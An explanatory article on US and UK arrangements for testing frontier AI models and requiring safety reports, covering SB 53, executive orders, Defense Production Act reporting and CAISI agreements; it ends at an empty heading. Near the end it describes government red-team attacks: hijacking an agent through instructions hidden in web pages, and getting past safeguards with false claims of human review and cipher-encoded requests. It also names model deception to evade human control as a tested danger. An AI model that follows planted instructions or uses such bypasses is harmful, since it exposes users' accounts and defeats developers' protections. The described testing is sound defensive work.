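# Voluntary government testing and mandatory safety reporting for frontier AI models

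## What is the difference between testing by agreement and reporting by law?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Before releasing a new model, they usually test it for abilities that could do serious harm. Governments want to know what such tests find, and have two main ways to find out. Developers can agree to let officials test the model before its release, or the law can require developers to report their own results. The United States has tried both since 2023.

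The rules define frontier models differently. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number as an interim threshold. President Donald Trump's order of June 2026 instead concerns a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. A company can estimate its computation before training starts, so it knows early whether a compute rule will apply, but it can't measure hacking ability until it has a model to test. Even then, a developer that doesn't know the classified threshold has to ask the government whether the model passes it.

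### What the tests look for

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), names three dangers that most later rules also address. A model might help people without expert training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets. It might also evade human control, for instance by deceiving the people who supervise it. SB 53 covers similar dangers and defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

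Much of the evidence comes from red-team tests, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. These tests can measure two different things. One is what the model is able to do. For that purpose a tester wants the model's refusals out of the way, and developers often supply the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, with versions that have reduced or no safeguards, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

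Tests also measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them, known as jailbreaking. Before Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. A model can have reassuring results on safeguards and alarming results on ability, so an official who reads only a summary needs to know which of the two it reports.

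### Why the developer knows more

Any researcher with an account can probe a model once it is on sale, but before release only the developer has it, along with the training records, the failed tests and the experience of staff who already use it. Developers also employ most of the people who know how to run these tests. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a think tank, said less than 1 percent of AI PhDs go into government. Axios also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million and needed $84 million a year for the tasks the administration had set it.

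This gap creates what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls an evidence dilemma for lawmakers. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but harm may occur while lawmakers wait for proof. Ziosi and colleagues would let developers design their own risk management, require them to disclose the evidence for it, and give public bodies the means to check it, an approach they see in SB 53. Voluntary testing also addresses the gap, by letting officials produce some of the evidence themselves.

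### Two questions, four arrangements

Debates about these policies often conflate two independent questions. One is whether the developer has any obligation. The other is whether the government gets access, meaning it can test the model itself, or only sees someone else's results.

| | Others see the developer's results | The government gets access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer may decline** | Voluntary publication: the safety frameworks that major developers published before California required them | Voluntary testing: CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
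| **The law obliges the developer** | Mandatory reporting: California's SB 53 | Mandatory testing (proposed): the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |

By 2025 the major developers were already voluntarily publishing their plans for managing dangerous abilities. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings that open SB 53, but complained that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes much of the statute as codifying what large companies already claimed to do. The law changed the legal status of the disclosures more than their content, and a developer that stops publishing now breaks the law.

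CAISI's agreements give officials access to the model itself, sometimes in classified settings where they can run tests that a company's own testers could not. But the agreements' coverage is limited. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic left out other frontier companies and did not provide for making the test results public.

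Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the same day that California's governor signed SB 53. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer above a compute threshold would have to take part before its model could go on the market.

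Voluntary and mandatory arrangements can apply to the same company. OpenAI has a testing agreement with CAISI, falls under SB 53, and published a safety framework before any law required one.

### Preclearance is a separate matter

Preclearance is a rule that a model may not be released until an authority approves it. It falls outside the four cells, which all concern information. CAISI can test a model thoroughly without having the power to block its release, and a licensing body could decide from the developer's paperwork alone. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* reports that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed something of this kind in September 2023, with a federal agency that developers would have to register with and that could issue licences. Mandatory testing before sale comes close to preclearance, but it becomes preclearance only if the model must also pass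 the test.

The June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot rely on that section to impose one, but Congress could still do so by statute. At least one developer, Anthropic, has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it acts through a transparent statutory process with technical grounds.

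### Five features to compare

Five questions cover what a developer or an official would want to know about a testing or reporting arrangement, most of which the label "voluntary" or "mandatory" leaves out.

1. Who runs the test? Government evaluators do so under CAISI's agreements. Under SB 53 the developer does, and a large developer must state how far outside evaluators took part.
2. Who chooses what to share, and when? SB 53 fixes the moment, at or before release, but lets the developer black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the cuts. Under the June 2026 order a participating developer offers access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
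3. Who receives it? SB 53 puts reports on new models in front of everyone. Reports of critical safety incidents, a defined set of serious events, go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law.
4. What happens after a bad result? SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must cover how risk assessments bear on the decision to release. The June 2026 order prescribes no response to a bad score, apart from bringing the model into the voluntary access scheme.
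5. What does refusal cost? Under SB 53 it can cost up to $1 million per violation, by Brookings' account. Leaving a voluntary agreement breaks no law.

The first question sometimes needs to be split, because the body that runs a test may also decide what counts as passing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June order for this. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic-intelligence service, has a leading role in setting the classified threshold and also decides which models cross it, and no outside party can catch a mistake.

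### A duty to report without a duty to test

Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, companies had to give the government the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a list of dangers. A company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had no result to report on that subject, and this did not breach the order. Roll Call reported that NIST would set standards for tests that companies "must undertake" before release, but section 4.2 contains no such duty.

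The order still counts as mandatory reporting because it legally required developers to give the government information, but it left the testing itself up to them. SB 53 narrows this gap indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities and comply with it, so the framework creates a duty to test. How strict that duty is depends heavily on what the company writes in its framework.

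### An optional programme that is costly to decline

The June 2026 programme poses the opposite problem. The order calls it voluntary and sets no penalty for staying out, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the programme's review windows and tier of trusted partners "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". By July, Axios had concluded that AI companies needed to keep the government happy, whatever the order's wording.

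Much of that pressure came from a separate decision on 12 June, when the government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. OpenAI then negotiated with the government before widely releasing its next model, GPT-5.6, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release it.

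The programme belongs in the voluntary cell because a developer may decline without breaking a law, although developers are under some pressure to take part. The directive to Anthropic is poor evidence of a penalty for declining, since Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing Fable before the launch and received the directive anyway. Commerce also used export control, a power that lies outside the voluntary programme and would exist without it. The episode did give every developer a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, and offering early access is an obvious way to do that. That pressure belongs under the fifth question, where legal penalties and other consequences need separate entries.

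### US frameworks from July 2023 to December 2026

Federal policy has moved quickly between these arrangements. The White House's fact sheet on the June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts Trump's cooperation with industry with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how an earlier draft of the order, also voluntary, fell through just before its signing ceremony in May.

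States also passed their own laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Trump responded to the spread of state laws with another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

The table's later federal entries come from Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Its information on the first testing agreements comes from MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

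| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | Roll Call |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety-test results | Federal Register |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | MeriTalk |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Congressional Research Service |
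| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan calls for removing burdensome regulation | White House |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Goodwin |
| 29 September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their mandatory testing bill | Congress |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order aimed at differing state AI laws | White House |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Goodwin |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a national legislative framework for AI | White House |
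| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary framework for pre-release access | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | The government restricts access to two Anthropic models | Anthropic |
| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts those restrictions | Miller |
| 3 August 2026 | A White House official says the voluntary hacking tests are final | Rozen |
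| September 2026 | The voluntary framework remains unpublished | CBS News |
| By November 2026 | New York and Illinois have frameworks similar to SB 53 | Ziosi and colleagues |

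## What did the 2023 US order require developers to report?

Most of President Biden's October 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing very powerful models or showed an intent to do so, and from anyone with a computing cluster large enough to train one. Until then, the White House had relied on the voluntary promises that companies made in July 2023.

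Section 4.2 specified who had to report and on which subjects, and left forms and deadlines to the Commerce Department. The section's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defense.

### Who had to report

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined partly by their capabilities. Such a model was trained on broad data, generally without human labels, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. A model with these abilities counted even if its safeguards blocked their use, for example by making it refuse all requests for help with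 a weapon.

The order also set interim thresholds in computing power. It told the Commerce Department to define replacements and update them regularly, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. The comparisons in the table are with OpenAI's older model GPT-3 and come from *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

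| What triggered a report | Interim threshold | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | About 318 times GPT-3's training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training | About a third of GPT-3's training |
| A computing cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second at its theoretical maximum, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | About 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips |

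A cluster just large enough to be reportable, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold for general models in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so they would take longer.

Few if any existing models exceeded the reporting threshold when Biden signed the order. According to a Time report cited by Morrison Foerster, an official said at a White House briefing that the administration had chosen the threshold to exclude current models but probably cover the next generation. A congressional research report put the threshold of 10²⁶ operations slightly above the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as noted in *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), a WIRED article republished by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

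The order does not make clear whether every model over the biological threshold counts as a dual-use foundation model. Morrison Foerster assumed that it would, since the required disclosures concern only dual-use foundation models. But a model trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences may have neither the broad training data nor the wide range of uses that the order's definition requires. When Commerce proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), it left such models to a separate survey.

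Cluster owners had less to report than developers. They had to disclose that they had acquired, were developing or possessed a cluster, along with its location and computing power. This requirement covered cloud companies that rent out machines but train no models themselves. Another part of section 4.2, which relied on a different emergency law, told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

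### The three kinds of information

Model developers had to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis" about their training, their model weights and their tests.

Developers had to report current and planned work on training dual-use foundation models, including the physical and digital security meant to stop sophisticated attackers from tampering with a model during training. Because the duty covered plans, a company had to report before it had anything to test.

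Companies had to report who owned and possessed their models' weights and how they protected them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission.

The third subject was red-team testing. Companies had to supply results, along with a description of what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved a model's performance on the tests. Until NIST issued guidance, the order listed four topics on which existing results were due:

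- whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software flaws and write code to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

This list is narrower than the order's definition of a dangerous model, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the use of deception to escape human control. A company with worrying results on nerve agents had no clear duty to report them under the interim list, although Commerce could ask for more information in its survey.

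### No duty to test and no link to release

The interim clause covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, and NIST's guidance may not have changed that. Section 4.1 directed NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct red-team tests, and section 4.2 required companies to report the results of testing based on those guidelines, but neither required a company to run a test. The question about test results in Commerce's proposed rule covered "relevant AI red-team testing" and did not mention NIST.

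Public descriptions, including the administration's own, went further than the order itself. The White House fact sheet *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) stated that companies must share the results of "all red-team safety tests" and that the measures would ensure systems were safe "before companies make them public". Carrier Management (2024) reported that Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview that companies "need to meet that bar".

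Michigan Public (2023) and Shepardson (2024) of Reuters also wrote that companies had to share test results before releasing their systems. Good Morning America told its audience that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product after a worrying result.

Section 4.2 does not give officials the power to block a model's release. It sets no standard that a model must meet and no waiting period before launch, and it doesn't mention release at all. Summaries that said otherwise had some basis in practice, since a company planning a large training run had to report the plan, and officials would normally hear about a model well before customers did. But this early notice did not establish that the model was safe, and nothing else in the order let officials hold back an unsafe one.

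### The legal power behind the reports

Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which includes the power to gather information. Title I, a separate part of the act, lets the president require companies to give certain contracts priority. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, drew this distinction in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to use the act, probably Title I, against Anthropic.

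Section 705 of the Act allows the president to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person, as far as he considers this "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Before using the power, the government must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already holds adequate data.

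Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that also administers export controls. A person who wilfully fails to file a required report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on training. The Act also lets the government seek a court order to enforce compliance, which would probably matter more.

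Section 705 also bars officials from publishing what companies file if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company employee who refuses to report. Biden's scheme therefore required companies to report to the government but not to the public, unlike California's SB 53.

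### Does a production law cover safety oversight?

Opposition to this use of the Act began before the first reports were due. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (January 2024) described a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against the reporting requirement. The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued for records of why the administration had invoked emergency powers. It argued in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) that AI "is a reality, not an emergency". The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* objected that nobody had yet proved that AI was vital to the national defense.

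Mehra (2025) made the most detailed legal case, in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center. She concedes that section 705 is broad but bases her argument on its requirement that the information serve the administration or enforcement of the Act. She reads the Act's purpose as ensuring that the country can produce and obtain the goods it needs for defense. The Act's definition of "national defense" includes military and energy production, stockpiling, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

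Past uses of the Defense Production Act partly support Mehra's reading. Eisenhower used it to expand mining, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply in 2023. Mehra concluded that the reports would mostly have helped officials design future regulation, and that using the Act for this went beyond its text and history. She thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in vague statutory language.

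In its proposed rule of September 2024, Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know who was building such models and whether it should stimulate their development. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military products, where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Commerce added that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used the same models to develop weapons.

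Some of these arguments fit the Act better than others. A survey of how many companies can build a strategic product is ordinary industrial research. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the bureau regularly surveys key industries and had recently done so for semiconductors. Reliability test results are also useful to a military buyer. The argument about adversaries has less to do with production, because it would justify collecting information on almost any dangerous technology. Commerce also proposed quarterly reports for as long as a company stayed above the thresholds, whereas an industry study normally ends.

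Mehra's account of the order's aims is the weaker part of her case. She objects to its "vague concerns" about bias and transparency, but the passages she quotes on fraud, discrimination and content labels come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists cover subjects such as biological weapons and hacking. Mehra herself thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Much of her disagreement is therefore with how Biden justified the reports, and a more tightly drafted order might have addressed it.

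Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question. The precedent remains, and according to Lawfare, it makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Lawfare also warned that a demand for reports and an order under Title I raise different legal questions. It wrote that the Act's core compulsion powers "were designed for steel mills and tank factories" (quoted in the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

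### From a survey to a proposed rule

BIS sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models the order covered. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to report every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety data. She did not say what the government might do with the information. Shepardson reported that companies had 30 days to respond and that Raimondo told him, "Any company that doesn't want to comply is a red flag for me."

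Three days later, the White House announced that it had used the Act to "compel" reports from the most powerful developers, in a statement quoted by Fox News (Norman-Diamond, 2024). The order required information on an ongoing basis, which a single survey could not provide. BIS proposed a standing rule on 11 September 2024.

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, if it was carrying out a reportable activity or planned one in the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that stopped all reportable work would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

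These dates were not tied to product launches. Suppose a company finished training a model in June, reported it on 15 July and answered the bureau's questions by mid-August. If it then ran its main red-team tests in late August, the rule would not have stopped it from launching the model in September, before its next filing date of 15 October.

BIS kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models but changed which clusters companies would have to report. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters. It also dropped the order's condition that the machines sit in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting a fast cluster by spreading it across several buildings. The proposal would count a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations, so a company that counted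 it as one would report half the true total.

BIS also added a fourth heading, for any other information on a model's safety and reliability or on risks to national security. The proposal presented this heading as part of the order's list, but the order has only three. The addition would have let BIS ask about the chemical and nuclear tests that the interim list had left out.

### How heavy was the burden?

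BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology companies. It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15.

Industry groups thought the bureau's estimate was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explained that one report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computers, build and test the models, and forecast customer demand. The Chamber asked for annual reports. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) would have accepted reports twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. Neither group offered its own estimate. Even ten times the bureau's figure would be less than two full-time employees work in a year. This supports the view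 in the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* that the cost was minimal compared with that of developing a large model.

The worry about confidentiality was better founded, because BIS wanted companies to notify it by ordinary email, and their later answers would describe how they protected some of the most valuable files in the world. CCIA asked for a more secure channel and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, partly because it put proprietary information at risk.

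The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, thought the rule required too little. Its submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed that companies hand over raw test data, including anomalous results, because companies tend to report averages. An average can hide the rare attempt in which a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and one such success may be enough to cause harm. Chaudhry also wanted BIS to know the testers' expertise and any financial ties they had to the developer.

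He also proposed that companies report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them, rather than waiting for the next filing, and that employees have a confidential channel to BIS if they believed their employer's report was misleading. Without such measures, the bureau would have depended on each company's own account of its tests, with little to check it against.

### Is computation a good trigger?

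A compute threshold is based on the assumption that the models that take the most computation to train are the ones most worth watching. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objected in the WIRED article that a model below such a threshold can still be dangerous. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, also argued that a smaller and better model may pose a great threat, and added that a huge one may pose little. She proposed thresholds based on performance, and noted that the US AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, had already recommended assessing capabilities in its draft guidelines of July 2024.

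A fixed compute threshold also becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Chaudhry noted that models were becoming more capable while needing less computation, so a dangerous ability that once took 10²⁶ operations could later appear well below the threshold. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to keep their models just under the threshold, and compared them with Nvidia, which had designed chips to fall just short of US export limits.

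The main argument for a computation threshold is that companies can estimate computation in advance, so it can trigger a report about a planned model, which a performance threshold can't. Training plans were among the main things the order required companies to report. Performance is a better guide to which finished models deserve close attention. The order allowed for both measures, since its definition of a dual-use model refers to ability and its computation figures were only interim. The Center for AI Policy supported computation as an "interim and evolving threshold", but BIS's first proposed update did not change the figure for general models.

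Omaar raised a separate difficulty with open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. Asking who owns and possesses the weights makes sense when one company keeps them on its own servers, but much less when a project has contributors in several countries and thousands of copies are in circulation.

### What officials learned

The best public evidence that companies complied is one sentence in a Commerce Department press release. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The release does not name any company, give the number of filings, or describe any result or any decision that officials made because of one.

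Journalist Aaron Holmes (2024) filed a public-records request with NIST, titled *AI disclosures*, for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had sent to Commerce under section 4.2. The request's public page lists it as awaiting a response and contains no company filings. BIS, rather than NIST, ran the survey, and the confidentiality rule in section 705 gave officials a strong reason to refuse in any case.

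No public record shows which companies answered the survey, which models they described, or whether any reported a dangerous result. It is also unclear how many companies were over the thresholds. In September 2024, nearly eight months after sending out the survey, BIS still estimated the number as a range starting at zero, and it noted in the proposed rule that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Officials may have learned a good deal from the filings about planned models and existing clusters but received few test results for models above the threshold.

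The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and it never did. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

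## How does a voluntary government test of an unreleased model work, and what does it find?

The 2023 order required companies to report to the Commerce Department, but it gave officials no way to run a model themselves. Officials got that access through voluntary agreements with developers. A developer that agrees to testing can learn the results while it can still change the product. The two main bodies that test this way are CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023.

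### The American agreements

CAISI started as the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit that the Biden administration created inside NIST after the 2023 order. On 29 August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what the parties intend without binding them as a commercial contract would. Under the memoranda, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it and its British counterpart planned to suggest safety improvements to them.

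NIST presented these tests as building on Biden's order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, but the agreements survived because the companies had never needed the order to share their models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his complaint about "censorship and regulations." NIST (2025) said that CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, and that it would continue to evaluate models' capabilities and risks.

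CAISI later renegotiated the two original agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft announced a partnership with the British government alongside the American one. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that one-off tests do too little for the science of evaluation, and that this science needs continuing work between developers, governments and researchers.

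By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published tests still carry the name CAISI. Under the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must sign voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. The examples listed do not include a model's evasion of human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's order. The centre must also assess Chinese and other foreign systems and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. That last task is in tension with the testing, because a worrying result about an American model is the kind of evidence a foreign regulator would want.

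### What the agreements leave unsaid

The announcements explain the purpose of the agreements but omit most of the details a lawyer would look for. They do not specify how many days before launch a developer must supply the model, or whether it must supply the final version. They also do not specify whether the developer must wait for the results before releasing the model, which other agencies may see those results, or how either side can end the arrangement. The renegotiated text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of the administration's priorities went into it.

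These gaps matter because "pre-release access" could mean getting the model a month before launch or the evening before, and a press release would not show the difference. The administration has been just as guarded about the separate access programme that Trump ordered in June 2026. It declined to produce key documents even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

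### Britain's institute

UK AISI also relies on developers' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Their paper, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and with drawing skilled engineers into government at below private-sector salaries. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

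UK AISI gets access to models through several kinds of arrangement. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and each includes a commitment to work with the institute. In late 2025, the institute also began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. One of its subjects is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. None of these arrangements guarantees access to future models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the institute might not get to test new models from either company.

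### One test from start to finish

The best-documented American case is the government's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI described the testing in a September 2025 blog post, which was covered by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

CAISI received early access in July 2025 and used it to learn how the agent was built, then attacked the agent after launch. Its testers found two security flaws that OpenAI had not known how to exploit. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

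OpenAI at first believed its other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported this to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

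The case is good evidence that government testers can find problems a capable company has missed. Before the test, OpenAI might well have reported the two flaws as harmless, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it. But CAISI found the flaws after release, so customers used the flawed product for a time. Early access in July helped CAISI understand the system, and it found the flaws because it had the right to keep testing afterwards.

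British tests from the same period show what else a developer may give testers. From May 2025, UK AISI examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent and then in GPT-5. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models that would not refuse requests. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks conversations, and it switched off some protections for them. This access lets testers learn more than an ordinary attacker, who has to defeat every layer of protection at once and learns little from a failure. Testers can remove the outer layers to find out whether the inner ones would hold alone, and they can see why the monitor let something through.

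UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes and to others by retraining the classifiers, the smaller models that flag dangerous content. Anthropic gave both governments' testers similar access to the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. The testers got past early versions of the safeguards by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request, and by writing requests in cipher. One of their attacks was general enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system rather than patching it.

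Some tests need a more secure setting because the questions used to check whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may be secret, as may the government's best hacking methods. CAISI leads the unclassified work and coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, which have the specialists for the classified work. Developers learn about weaknesses in their own products, but the announcements don't make clear how much they learn about classified tests.

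### What the published tests found

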